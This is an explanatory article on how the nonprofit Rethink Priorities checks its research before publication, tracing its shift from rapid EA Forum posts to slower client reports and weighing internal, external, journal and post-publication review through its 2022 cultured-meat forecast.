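# How Rethink Priorities reviews its research before publication, and the debate over rigor and speed

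## Why Rethink Priorities moved from quick publication to slower reports

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research organization that advises foundations and charities on how to do the most good with their money and staff. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) founded it in 2018. Its researchers study animal welfare, global health and development, AI and public opinion. They also work on cause prioritization, comparing whole problems, such as global health and AI risk, to decide where the next dollar should go. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025), Davis, Kieran Greig and colleagues put the core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, assuming no growth. Davis counted 84 clients in 2025, including the Gates Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that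 year (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

The organization grew quickly. In 2018 Davis worked on it full-time and Wildeford worked on it alongside a data science job. Two years later Rethink Priorities (2020) reported 16 staff and spending of about $833,000 for the year. In June 2023 *Five Years of Rethink Priorities*, by Wildeford and Davis, reported 70 core staff and 30 contractors. Rethink Priorities had raised about $10.7 million in 2022, 40% of it from Open Philanthropy, according to a breakdown in the comments under that post.

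Most of Rethink Priorities' early readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Anyone can post research on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, without prior review, and readers can vote and comment on it.

"Review" can mean several things. In internal review, managers or colleagues at the organization that produced a draft check it. In external review, the organization asks outsiders to assess the draft before release. In academic peer review, which also happens before release, a journal's editors send the manuscript to independent, usually anonymous experts and accept or reject it on their advice. In post-publication evaluation, experts assess work that is already public and usually publish their assessment alongside it. Only academic peer review lets outsiders reject a paper.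 An organization that arranges its own external review can overrule the reviewers or publish before they respond.

### The case for speed in 2018

When the founders, Hurford and Davis, announced the project in March 2018, two of their research principles concerned pace. They promised to publish shorter pieces more often, instead of "sprawling research less frequently". They planned to divide their findings into "minimal publishing units", each just large enough to stand on its own, so that readers could follow and build on each one. They also wanted quick feedback, and aimed to go from initial research to a first publication in about a month.

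Publishing monthly mattered because the founders had committed to a six-month test phase and said they would close down if they saw no discernible impact within the first year. In a six-month test, monthly publication gives a team perhaps six chances to find out whether anybody uses its work, rather than the one chance it would get at the end by writing a single long report.

Readers asked in the comments why Hurford and Davis did not join an existing organization. One reason was that they worried about "the slow publication cycle of existing organizations" and about how little public discussion there was of cause prioritization. They wanted to "experiment and fail fast". They also hoped to build a track record, and short, frequent publications were a sensible way to do that. When one commenter pointed out that prioritization research is difficult and that the team had no history of producing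 it, the reply was, "Give us a moment to establish a track record first."

The early output roughly followed the plan. *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) reports that by June 2018 the project had published analyses of the benefits and cost-effectiveness of vaccines, and would soon publish a reanalysis of the charity Animal Equality's study of video and virtual reality.

Quick publication improves accuracy only if readers respond. In a public question session that Rethink Priorities held on the EA Forum in December 2019, an admirer remarked that most of its pieces, at least those on animals, drew plenty of votes but little discussion. Davis answered that staff shared work directly with funders and particular researchers, and had made no significant effort to encourage more debate in the wider movement. So staff did get feedback, but much of it probably came through private conversations with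 a few people. Such conversations are useful for learning whether a report helped someone decide, but much less useful for finding a mistake in a spreadsheet.

### Quantity or quality?

In the same session, which the staff opened on 12 December 2019, a Forum user called redmoonsoaring wrote that Rethink Priorities "seems to err more towards quantity of research over quality than other organizations", and asked whether this was a conscious decision and whether others should copy it. The user contrasted Rethink Priorities with the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, where people with doctorates wrote articles for academic journals. Rethink Priorities mostly published blog posts and, the user believed, had one PhD on staff. It had two, with three more people working toward the degree. The user conceded that journals and academic training do not guarantee better work.

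Ozzie Gooen, who worked at another Oxford institute near the Global Priorities Institute and had ties to Rethink Priorities' parent organization at the time, replied first. Gooen agreed that the two groups formatted their work very differently but doubted that Rethink Priorities' work was worse on average. Gooen suggested inspecting each group's work closely and comparing the number of errors. Nobody in the thread had done that for either organization, so the disagreement about quality rested on impressions.

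Davis answered for the organization. Davis thought a direct comparison was unfair because the two groups had different aims and audiences. Rethink Priorities had considered journals for many projects but had not prioritized them, because Davis and colleagues did not see them as the best route to impact or as their own comparative advantage. Davis denied the main charge, saying "we don't deliberately err more towards quantity over quality". The staff did weigh the time that further research would take, as Davis supposed everyone in the movement did, and they tried to publish more often because they wanted "(relatively) shorter feedback loops". Davis took no position on whether other organizations should publish more in journals.

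Davis rejected quantity as a goal but accepted frequency as one. A team that publishes more often to get faster feedback will, at some point, stop work on a piece that another month would have improved, so a reader who judges individual reports may not notice much difference between the two goals.

Wildeford said Rethink Priorities wrote for people in the effective altruism movement and organizations aligned with it. Elsewhere in the same session, Wildeford described academic publication as "a long process with unclear value for our organization". The staff had chosen to publish on the EA Forum because they thought decision-makers were most likely to see the work there, and that few people click through to a separate PDF. A journal's approval may add credibility for a grantmaker with a decision to make, but it arrives late.

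Rethink Priorities sought reviews of its research even when it skipped journals. Jason Schukraft, one of the researchers, told the Rethink Priorities session that high-quality feedback was always available from at least half a dozen people. David Moss, who ran surveys and other empirical studies, said that outside academics had reviewed that work extensively. Derek Foster, a colleague with a background in health economics, had more difficulty. Foster had asked several academics to look at draft posts or sections of them, and some had helped a great deal, but they rarely had time to engage fully. Foster often worried about "making dumb mistakes, or just reinventing the wheel", and reported that waiting for experts caused substantial delays, even in the years when the organization published quickly. Access to reviewers may have depended on the field, since Moss's studies overlapped with Moss's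 own academic research, while Foster had no such network.

### What the clients wanted

By 2021, more of Rethink Priorities' work was for paying clients. That June, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued in *EA needs consultancies* (2021) that his organization and others like it could do much more with access to more analysis, but that their needs changed too often to justify hiring permanent staff for it.

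In the comments, a Rethink Priorities researcher wondered whether the organization had set its standards higher than it needed to, since a rougher report might still be worth the money. Muehlhauser suspected the opposite. A manager who has supervised an employee for two years knows where that person's work tends to be weak and checks there, but a client who buys a report from near-strangers doesn't know where to check. The client therefore needs to see clear reasoning and thorough vetting to trust the report, especially if the client has money to spare and very little time. Muehlhauser still advised Rethink Priorities to keep its current quality, or raise it only slightly, and to grow quickly. The researcher replied that the organization was then putting more of its resources into output than into quality.

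That reply makes it less clear that the founders slowed down simply because they saw the stakes rise. Two years before they explained their change of pace, at least one staff member described the priority as producing more reports at about the same standard. Individual reports may still have taken longer while a growing team produced more of them.

### The founders' explanation in 2023

In June 2023, Wildeford and Davis revisited their launch principles and wrote that they had followed the speed principles in 2018 and 2019 but had since moved away from them. They mentioned "many reasons" and explained one at length. Every project involves a choice between finishing sooner and spending more time on certainty and accuracy. At the start, other organizations expected little from Rethink Priorities and did not rely on it. By 2023 they expected more and did rely on it, and mistakes had become more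 serious because clients were basing decisions worth millions of dollars on the findings.

Extra checking is worth more when more money depends on the recommendation. Suppose, hypothetically, that another month of checking cuts the chance of recommending a worthless program from 10% to 5%. If a donor will give $10,000 based on the recommendation, the month saves $500 on average, which does not cover the researcher's pay. If a foundation will give $5 million, the month saves $250,000 on average.

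By then, the global health team alone had produced 23 commissioned reports, most of them for Open Philanthropy, and Wildeford and Davis credited the work with influencing decisions that directed millions of dollars. Commissioned research answers a client's question, and the client receives it before the public does, if it is published at all.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much checking is right. The founders did not report how many errors they made in the quick years or the slower ones, so readers cannot tell how much the extra time improved accuracy. Accuracy was also not the main complaint in the feedback they had published earlier. In 2020, after a survey and interviews with decision-makers, Rethink Priorities reported that people wanted more communication and better visual presentation. It kept the detailed answers confidential, though, so criticism of its accuracy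 may have stayed private. Delay also has drawbacks, and the organization admitted in 2023 that it had spent too long on some projects.

It also matters whether the slow version of a report is the client's or the public's. A foundation that commissions a study acts on the copy it receives, and the founders' reasoning applies fully to that copy. The public version often comes later and takes extra work. One example, raised under Muehlhauser's post, is a report for Open Philanthropy on charter cities, which are new cities with their own special laws. Two researchers spent 100 hours on the original. Preparing it for publication took them another 10 to 15 hours, plus the time of colleagues who reviewed it. This work was spread over five weeks, during which the client already had the original.

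Wildeford and Davis did not want every report to be long. They praised their global health team's recent shallow investigations of weather forecasting and the World Health Organization's Essential Medicines List. Shallow investigations are time-limited reports that survey a problem and possible responses. The researchers stated how confident they were in their claims and how many hours they had spent. This approach saves researchers time and helps readers judge how much to rely on the conclusions. A funder who reads that a conclusion rests on a few weeks of work and moderate confidence can treat it as a reason to investigate further before making a large grant.

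The labels are useful only if they are accurate, and even careful authors make mistakes. The published charter cities report estimated the time spent on it, but one of its authors later noticed that the estimate covered only the original version, because nobody had updated it for the public one.

The founders also cautioned that this type of research "isn't viable or desirable for all topics and questions". They did not name any, but a likely example is their Moral Weight Project, which compares how intensely different species can feel pleasure and pain. It built on earlier research into whether invertebrates can suffer, which a few weeks' survey of existing studies could hardly have replaced. Audience probably matters too. A client who commissioned a shallow report can ask its writers how far to trust it, but a stranger may hear the conclusion secondhand, without learning how many hours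 it took or how confident the writers were. Gooen had made a similar complaint in the 2019 thread, that people online amplify and misunderstand a lot of what appears on the Forum.

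## How a report is checked, from first draft to publication

*Our research process*, the fullest public account of review at Rethink Priorities, covers one department, the Global Health and Development team. Melanie Basnak, then one of the team's two managers, wrote it after the team had grown from four people to ten during 2022. She and the other manager, Tom Hird, oversaw eight researchers with backgrounds in economics, medicine, science and policy. The researchers considered themselves generalists and were rarely experts in the topics they took on. Most of their reports were shallow investigations.

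The process may have changed since then. Basnak now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and in August 2026 Rethink Priorities was advertising for a director to set the team's strategy and oversee its research.

### Five weeks and two internal reviews

A project starts with a brief that sets out the questions to be answered. The client writes it, or the managers do if there is no client. Two or three researchers take on the project, normally led by a senior one, though three early projects had a single researcher and four had no senior researcher. On average, two researchers each spent about 60% of their time on a project for five weeks, or six person-weeks in total. Some projects took only a week or two.

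In the first week, the researchers look for the cruxes in the brief, the questions whose answers would most change the conclusion, and meet the client to settle the scope. They hold a "premortem" to list the main difficulties they expect and decide how to deal with each. They also write to experts straight away, since replies can be slow, and send the client rough first impressions.

During weeks two and three, the researchers read the literature, interview experts and write a first draft. After an internal review, the draft goes to the client, who discusses it with the team in a debrief meeting. In weeks four and five, the researchers fill gaps, finish their calculations, and write an executive summary and a section on what remains uncertain. The final draft goes through a second internal review and another debrief with the client. From week six, the team reviews what worked and what didn't,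 answers any follow-up questions from the client and polishes the report for publication.

The manager overseeing the project reads the drafts thoroughly. The other manager often reads them too, and sometimes so does a researcher who has not worked on the project. These reviews usually happen about two days before the draft is due. In two days an author can correct a misread study or a confusing paragraph, but would struggle to repeat a literature search or rebuild a model.

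The schedule leaves the least time for checking quantitative models, such as estimates of how much good a program does per dollar. Researchers sometimes build these in time for the first draft but often leave them until weeks four and five. A model built that late gets one internal review before the client receives the final draft.

In a December 2020 question session with Rethink Priorities staff, Jason Schukraft advised young researchers to get used to showing unpolished work to people they respect, because early feedback is often much more valuable than late feedback. Schukraft later helped supervise one of the team's reports. The rough notes the team sends clients in week one fit that advice better than its late models do.

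### The version the client gets

Before publishing a report, the team takes steps it did not take for the client's version. It contacts the experts it interviewed to check that it has represented their views accurately and to get permission to quote them. It also makes the formatting consistent and adds an editorial note and acknowledgements. The report then goes through another round of internal review, which Rethink Priorities describes as "particularly thorough".

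A client can therefore use a report to make a grant before its most thorough review, and before experts have checked how it describes their views. This order is odd for an organization whose founders justified slower work by the money that depends on clients' decisions. Unlike the public, clients can question the researchers at two debriefs and ask for more work afterward, which gives them some protection. Part of the last round of review may also concern wording that matters only in public. Without a comparison of client and public versions, outsiders can't tell how often that round changes a conclusion.

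The gap between versions can be long. In August and September 2024 the team worked on a model of lead poisoning for Open Philanthropy and Pure Earth, a pollution nonprofit. Rethink Priorities' *Improving the Lead Impact Model* (2025), the public version, is a revision from July 2025, about ten months later. It opens by warning that the model "is not ready to guide resource allocation or policy decisions". The public record does not show whether the 2024 version carried the same warning. But these clients were unusually well placed to know the model's weaknesses. Pure Earth had built the original, and two of the Rethink Priorities staff on the project, Hird and James Hu, later joined Open Philanthropy to manage grants for its lead exposure fund.

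### Interviews, client comments, quotation checks and external review

People outside the organization contribute to most of the team's reports, but usually without assessing the whole draft.

While still working on a report, the researchers interview experts to gather evidence and opinion. They find academics, executives, practitioners and officials through clients, their own contacts and cold messages. On polarizing topics, they try to include people who disagree. The number of interviews varies a great deal. The researchers spoke to 12 experts for a report on lead paint, but only one for a report on whether prizes encourage innovation. Interviewees who don't see the draft can't point out that it misreads a study or leaves out an important one.

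Clients see both drafts and have a strong reason to want the right answer. They know which decision the report is meant to inform, so they can spot a section that doesn't help, but they may not have time to check the evidence themselves.

A quotation check is narrower because the expert confirms only that the report represents their own views fairly. They might approve every sentence about those views even if the report's main estimate is wrong.

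None of these contributions is external review. The team wrote that it "would like to encourage and participate in external review processes in the future". It imagined an exchange in which researchers at other global health, development and climate organizations, or academics, would review its work and it would review some of theirs. It was already willing to share unpublished reports with other researchers, who could comment if they wished.

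A reader of the Forum copy of the post asked who decides what a report concludes. The reader argued that when an organization in a rich country does research that will direct money or policy in poorer ones, local experts should have a "seat at the table" in reviewing the research and drawing conclusions, as well as in providing data. Interviewing more local experts would only partly meet this objection, because the team would still decide how to interpret their answers.

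### Who reviewed particular reports

Acknowledgements in published reports suggest that some outsiders were reading drafts before the team said it hoped for external review. Jenny Kudymowa and Ruby Dickson researched and wrote Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries* for the charity evaluator GiveWell between November 2021 and January 2022, supervised by Schukraft and Hird. The report credits five people with "helpful comments on drafts": David Reinstein, William McAuliffe, Greer Gosnell, James Hu and Bjorn Larsen. Gosnell and Hu were on the global health team, and Reinstein had been on Rethink Priorities' staff in 2020. Larsen appears to have been an outsider.

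The researchers thanked their interviewees separately, so readers can tell who commented on a draft and who only answered questions. The acknowledgements leave out which draft each person read, how much of it they read, and whether they commented before GiveWell received the report or during the later revision for publication.

For the 2025 lead report, Hird supervised the original research and Aisling Leow supervised publication. Kudymowa and Hu, who led the project, thanked 20 people for speaking with them and six more for "useful discussions and feedback": Drew McCartor, Carol Sumkin, Ruby Dickson, John Firth, Leow and Lee Crawfurd. That phrase could mean anything from a full set of comments to one conversation.

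Pure Earth was the outside organization most closely involved. One of its research associates, Chris Kinally, joined as a co-author during the revision. Kinally could bring specialist knowledge to the whole report, but this was collaboration rather than independent review, because Pure Earth had also developed the model, supplied much of the data and received the original report. Not every known problem was fixed before publication, despite the long interval. Pure Earth had been checking the quality of its data during the project, but the researchers ran out of time to use the latest revision.

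Less public information is available about how Rethink Priorities reviews its work on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey about goals for reducing extreme risks from AI. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it considered knowledgeable and received 107 responses. The Forum post announcing the results lists no reviewers and links to a separate document for the full acknowledgements.

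The survey results were at first available only on request. When a reader asked why, the researcher in charge cited the report's information-sharing policy and said that requests were generally approved within 24 hours. The researcher later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the balance of risks and benefits seemed different by then and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. Many specialists could therefore read the survey even though the organization had not fully published it.

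Staffing also differed between departments. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a set of case studies on how AI systems similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 spread between organizations. It presents one researcher's findings, mostly from a fellowship with the AI governance team. The global health team usually assigns two or three researchers to a report, so each author has at least one colleague who knows the material well enough to question it.

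### The workshop on digital consciousness

The worldview investigations team works on philosophical questions that affect how donors should compare causes, such as whether AI systems could be conscious, meaning that they have experiences of their own. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system maintains a model of itself. Four of the six authors worked at Rethink Priorities.

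They thanked Jeff Sebo, Bob Fischer, Alex Rand, David Moss, Oscar Horta, Joe Emerson and Luhan Mikaelson for discussions and feedback. They also thanked audiences at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy and at a conference on AI consciousness and welfare. They did not call anyone a reviewer or say who had read the full paper.

Sebo, who directs the New York University center, held a workshop on the model in 2025. According to Davis, the workshop was meant to inform the forthcoming model, and its participants came from major AI labs, universities and research nonprofits. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's work on AI consciousness and welfare, also lists the workshop among the center's activities. The center hosted a separate public launch on 23 January 2026, the day Rethink Priorities planned to release the results.

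The workshop was the outside input closest to external review in these projects, since specialists discussed the model while its authors could still change it. *Strategic directions for a digital consciousness model* had also set out the design aims on the EA Forum before there were results, which gave the public an early chance to object. The acknowledgements don't list the workshop's participants or the criticisms that led to changes, so readers know that experts examined the model but not what they thought of it.

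### What a project costs and why many stay private

Wildeford (2023) said in *AMA*, a question session on the EA Forum, that a typical short project cost $20,000 to $40,000 and a typical in-depth one $70,000 to $100,000. A year of a new researcher's work cost about $174,000: $87,000 in salary, $28,000 in taxes, benefits and similar expenses, $31,000 for operations and $28,000 for management. An average global health project takes six person-weeks, which at that rate would cost about $20,000, the bottom of the range for a short project. By late 2025, Davis was quoting $30,000 to $60,000 for independent global health projects of around four weeks.

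Wildeford guessed that Rethink Priorities had produced more than 100 pieces of work in 2022 and said that it had published less than half. Some of the unpublished work was confidential from the start. The organization meant to publish other pieces but lacked the time or money, because clients did not prioritize public reports or pay for them.

The clients' position is understandable, because by the last debrief they have their answer, and a polished public version mostly helps other people. Producing one need not cost much. At the 2023 rate, the authors' extra hours on the public charter cities report come to roughly $1,000. But the global health researchers usually went straight from one project to the next, which left little time for this work.

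When the team described its process, four of its 23 commissioned reports were public. It intended to publish 13 more and keep six private. For some reports, it lacked the client's permission or had other good reasons to withhold them, and some were so specialized that it doubted their value to readers would justify the work of publishing them. The team had begun hiring to clear the backlog and hoped to publish future reports within three months of completing them.

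Three months seems to have been optimistic. In late 2025 Davis wrote that many global health reports still appeared "several months after project completion", after editing and approval by clients. The lead model took about ten months. Davis did not say what clients could change during that process, which makes it harder to judge how independent the public version is.

The backlog also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the organization's research. They see only the reports that clients agreed to release and staff thought worth preparing, and those reports have had an extra round of review. The public reports are therefore not a random sample, though the unpublished ones may be just as good.

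### The promise of open methods

In November 2025, Davis promised that Rethink Priorities would increase transparency in 2026 by "publishing open methods and discussing limitations and null results candidly". A null result is a finding that an expected effect or opportunity isn't there.

The consciousness model was the first major test of that promise. Shiller and colleagues documented its methods well, publishing the full list of indicators, the assumptions connecting them to each perspective, tests of how much the starting probabilities mattered, and a code repository. A critic who thinks the model gives too much weight to biology, for example, can find that assumption and change it.

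They were also open about how little data they had. Sixteen experts assessed the large language models of 2024, but only six completed the full survey. Two experts assessed chickens, one assessed humans, and one assessed ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Thirteen consciousness experts rated how plausible they found each perspective. The researchers called data collection a significant bottleneck and said that a more complete survey would state its sampling strategy and test whether the sample was large enough. They also acknowledged that nobody can check their model against known cases of consciousness in other beings, so they relied partly on whether its results looked sensible for humans, chickens and ELIZA.

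The researchers' main finding was that the evidence counted against consciousness in the 2024 language models, though they stressed that it was far from decisive. The likelihood ratio was 0.433, which means the evidence reduced the odds of consciousness to a little under half their previous value.

Updated results from the model later reached the public before the full paper behind them was available. In August 2026 *The Economist* used the model with newer data and a calibration process from a version that Shiller and colleagues had yet to publish. They directed readers to a video for more details.

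One well-documented model can't show that the whole organization kept its promise. In February 2026 Rethink Priorities announced other new work alongside it in *We've launched the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, including summaries of surveys on cause prioritization among American adults and members of the effective altruism movement. Null results are harder to track because outsiders have no full list of completed projects to compare with the published ones. In 2023 Wildeford described a common kind of null result, in which researchers look into an area that seems unpromising and confirm that it is. Publishing that result could save another funder from paying for the same investigation, but if the work was commissioned, the client has to agree and someone has to pay for the public version.

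## What internal and outside reviewers can catch

Whether a reviewer catches an error and gets it fixed depends largely on the reviewer's expertise in the subject, independence from the authors, and power to stop publication. Hardly any reviewers have all three. A manager at Rethink Priorities can hold back a draft, but may know no more about lead paint or cell biology than the researchers do, and also wants the project finished. An outside specialist may spot a misused term at once, but the organization can ignore the advice.

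The table gives the typical position of five kinds of reviewer, though individuals vary a good deal.

| Reviewer | Expertise in the subject | Independence from the authors | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Varies, often a generalist | Low: answers for the same project | High |
| Colleague from another team | Often better on methods than on the subject | Moderate: same employer | Usually none |
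| Invited outside expert | High, if the organization finds the right person | Moderate: the organization chooses and may pay the reviewer | None |
| Anonymous journal referee | Usually high | High | Indirect: advises editors, who can reject |
| Public evaluator | High if commissioned, unpredictable among volunteers | Usually high, but a signed critic may have relationships to protect | None: the work is already public |

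A patient reader can find a copying error by checking the original source, but it takes a specialist to notice that a question combines two unrelated kinds of ingredient. A reviewer's independence matters most when a conclusion suits the organization or its client, because colleagues may share the assumptions behind it. If a reviewer finds a serious problem and the authors disagree, it matters whether the reviewer can block publication. Even a journal has limited power to do so, since authors can post a rejected paper on the EA Forum the same day.

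### The cultured-meat forecast of 2022

Cultured meat is grown from animal cells in a factory. If it became cheap and plentiful, it could spare enormous numbers of farmed animals, so animal welfare funders want to know how likely that is. Companies' forecasts had been poor. Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* found that 75 of the 84 public predictions whose deadlines had passed were wrong.

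Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang then organized a forecast, which Rethink Priorities published in 2022 as *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*. Neither was an expert in the field. They relied heavily on three techno-economic analyses, studies that estimate what a product would cost under stated assumptions, and trusted the pessimistic one by David Humbird most. They wrote 29 questions and paid five highly ranked users of the forecasting site Metaculus and one cultured-meat scientist to answer them. Each had 15 hours to spend between 27 October and 15 November 2021, and none could see the others' answers.

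The main questions asked how likely it was that yearly sales would pass certain volumes, assuming that no transformative AI arrived first.

| Yearly sales above | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 metric tons | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

For scale, the world produces about 545 million metric tons of meat and seafood a year. Dullaghan and Zhang concluded that a small push was unlikely to make cultured meat widely available soon, and that funders might do better to support the industry over the long term or back alternatives.

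To combine the six answers, they converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. This method gives more weight to very low probabilities than a simple average does. Suppose two forecasters say 40% and four say 2%. The simple average is about 15%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6%.

The review before release seems to have been mostly internal. Dullaghan thanked Zhang, Jacob Peacock, Jason Schukraft and Peter Wildeford for feedback and contributions. Some cultured-meat scientists had also talked informally with the team about whether the cost studies were plausible. Dullaghan mentioned no external review of the draft.

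The authors found a conceptual error in one of the three cost studies, and CE Delft, the consultancy that wrote it, corrected the error. They also disclosed that their own question about the cost of amino acids, the building blocks of protein, had wrongly included recombinant proteins, which are unrelated and more expensive. Dullaghan admitted that this might have biased the answers, and none of the six forecasters seemed to have noticed.

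Readers of the Forum version improved its presentation. One asked for total meat production figures, without which the forecasts were hard to interpret, and Dullaghan added them. Another objected that the forecast didn't account for advanced AI. Zhang replied that the forecast was conditional on no such AI arriving, but accepted blame for burying that condition in the methods section.

### What The Unjournal's evaluators found

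The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, arranges post-publication evaluations. Its specialists pick research that could affect important decisions, and a manager recruits academics or senior practitioners to assess it for about $50 an hour. The evaluators write a detailed report, rate the work numerically and judge what tier of journal it deserves. Authors can reply, and evaluators can adjust their reports. The Unjournal then publishes the evaluations and any replies with the manager's summary. By May 2026 it had produced more than 100 evaluations of more than 53 papers, according to *Cultivated Meat Workshop* (Reinstein, 2026).

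David Reinstein, the co-director who managed the evaluation of the cultured-meat forecast, once worked at Rethink Priorities. One evaluator, the economist and forecaster David Manheim, acknowledged that his criticism partly reflected a view he had formed before the forecast existed. The other, Estere Seinkmane, is a biologist who works in cellular agriculture, the field under assessment. The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* identifies all three people, so readers can allow for their connections and prior views.

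Manheim thought the exercise was well designed but too small. Two forecasters were fairly optimistic and four were pessimistic, and they had no chance to discuss their reasoning and revise their forecasts. The headline figure was a 9% chance of passing 50 million tons, but two of the six had put the chance above 40%. Dullaghan's report gave the average gap between the highest and lowest answers, 48 percentage points, and linked to every forecast, but a funder who read only the summary table would have missed the disagreement.

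Manheim also found that a reference table prepared for the forecasters seemed to confuse grams with kilograms, overstating CE Delft's cost for a growth factor, a protein that makes cells multiply, about a thousandfold. In a reply published by The Unjournal, one of the authors agreed that the error looked like a typo but doubted that it was critical, partly because nobody knew which forecasters had used the table.

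A subtler problem concerned consumers. Dullaghan had reported that public approval did not look like a major constraint, citing a 70% chance that most people surveyed in 2031 would be willing to try cultured meat. But that estimate assumed that companies had already produced 10,000 tons of it. If they had, people would probably be fairly willing to eat it, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether public resistance could stop the industry from reaching that point.

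Manheim's larger objections were to the framing. The cost studies were conditional, and their highest prices assumed that ingredients would stay as expensive as they were at the time. Manheim thought the authors should have made this clear, and noted that the price of one important growth factor had since fallen by a couple of orders of magnitude. Manheim also argued that the authors had overlooked luxury products, which could earn profits early and pay for the larger factories that bring prices down, much as Tesla began with an expensive sports car.

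The luxury objection is only partly fair. Rethink Priorities had explained that it cared about volume because it wanted to know whether donations could help replace farmed meat, and a company can profit from cultured tuna without sparing many animals. Most of the volume questions also counted meat sold at any price. But Rethink Priorities said little about how luxury sales might lead to mass production, which could matter a great deal by 2051.

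Seinkmane's main concern was the forecast's age. It relied on data from 2020 and 2021, which were themselves somewhat old. Regulators had approved one cultured-meat product by 2022 and at least eight by 2025. The panel had given a 52% chance that the field would have more than 250 researchers in 2036, and Seinkmane believed it already did. Companies were claiming costs below $20 per kilogram, though Seinkmane warned that they had an interest in saying so. These claims are also weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because Dullaghan's 2022 report had already listed a company's claim of $17.

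Both evaluators thought the forecast was too pessimistic in important respects. Manheim also expected sales to stay below 100,000 tons in 2031 but thought the forecast's 46% figure for 2051 was far too low. The evaluators still rated the work well, at 85 and 70 out of 100. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, called it methodologically sound but "limited and misleading".

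### What the earlier review missed

Reviewers could have caught some of these problems in 2021. Anyone who compared the reference table with CE Delft's original could have found the units error. A cell biologist would probably have caught the mistake about proteins, and an experienced forecaster could have questioned the wording on consumers. But no reviewer could have known about products that regulators approved in 2023.

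The timing of the review may have mattered as much as the reviewers' expertise. Once the panel had answered, the authors could disclose a faulty question but could not fix it without asking the forecasters again. An outside specialist would have been most useful before 27 October 2021, when there were only questions and reference tables to check. But reviewers normally see a report when it is nearly finished.

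It is too early to know whether the forecast was wrong, because its earliest production deadline is the end of 2031. Until then, "too pessimistic" is the judgment of two people. The case also can't show how often Rethink Priorities' internal review misses errors. The Unjournal chose this report partly because it seemed influential and the news about cultured meat had improved, so criticism was more likely than for a report picked at random. Nobody knows whether different reviewers in 2022 would have changed the conclusion.

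The report's effect on funding is also uncertain, and neither Manheim nor The Unjournal gave figures for it. Manheim wrote that the report had reduced philanthropic funding and might therefore have helped fulfill its own prediction. The Unjournal said more cautiously that the report "may have contributed" to lower support.

### The case for anonymous expert review

The philosopher David Thorstad argued on the blog *Reflective Altruism* in June 2023 that effective altruists should put much more of their research through academic peer review.

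According to Thorstad, journal review combines several protections. Referees are specialists with a record of publishing in the field. Anonymity lets them criticize a paper without fear of retaliation. At least two usually report on each manuscript, and editors can demand changes. Research on the EA Forum typically has none of these protections. Thorstad thought even commissioned reviews fell short. Open Philanthropy, for instance, tended to tell authors who their reviewers were, and Thorstad had never heard of it scrapping a report after bad reviews.

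In a survey of academics by Mark Ware, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. Their answers are useful because they know the system's drawbacks, but the survey measures satisfaction, and authors may not notice the errors that their referees missed.

Thorstad also cited research on how reviewed work later fared. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that, among submissions to four leading economics journals, papers with stronger referee recommendations later received more citations. Another study found a similar pattern among US medical research grants. So referees can recognize work that other researchers will find valuable. But citations are a poor guide to accuracy, and a much-cited paper can still contain a thousandfold error in a table.

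Thorstad also argues that peer review gives work credibility, because many scholars assume that unreviewed work is not worth reading and never engage with it, however good it is. An organization that wants to persuade economists or AI researchers therefore has a reason to use journals even if its internal checks are excellent. The argument is weaker for a report that one foundation commissioned to help it make one grant.

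### How well journal review works

Referees often disagree. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 45 studies, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was only 0.34. One reviewer's score therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other's. Larger panels give more consistent ratings. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the mean scores of two separate panels of four would correlate at about 0.67, but journals already struggle to recruit two reviewers.

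Referees also miss mistakes. Aczel and colleagues cited research on psychology journals in which 18% of statistical results were reported incorrectly, even though the papers had passed review. They also described bias at one computing conference, where reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely than those who could not to recommend papers by famous people and from top universities and companies.

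Most research on peer review cannot establish causation, so Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments conducted inside working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Boudreau concluded that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The verdict depends most on who reviews a paper and what they know. Many other interventions changed how reviewers or authors behaved but had little effect on reviewers' judgments.

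Boudreau rejected the view that peer review is highly ineffective, but the experiments rarely measured its cost or delay, and none could compare reviewers' verdicts with a paper's true quality. Reviewers normally judge whether a result is plausible without repeating the analysis. For an organization like Rethink Priorities, this suggests that choosing the right specialist matters more than designing an elaborate review form, and that someone still needs to check the calculations in the spreadsheet.

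Journals can also undervalue applied research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described how David Roodman, a researcher there, reexamined the leading studies on incarceration and crime. Roodman found fatal flaws in about half of them and reached a different conclusion than their abstracts suggested. Many journals rejected his paper. Karnofsky thought this was because it offered no new method or theory. But a funder deciding whether to support criminal justice reform would have found it far more useful than most papers those journals accepted.

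### Paying experts to review drafts

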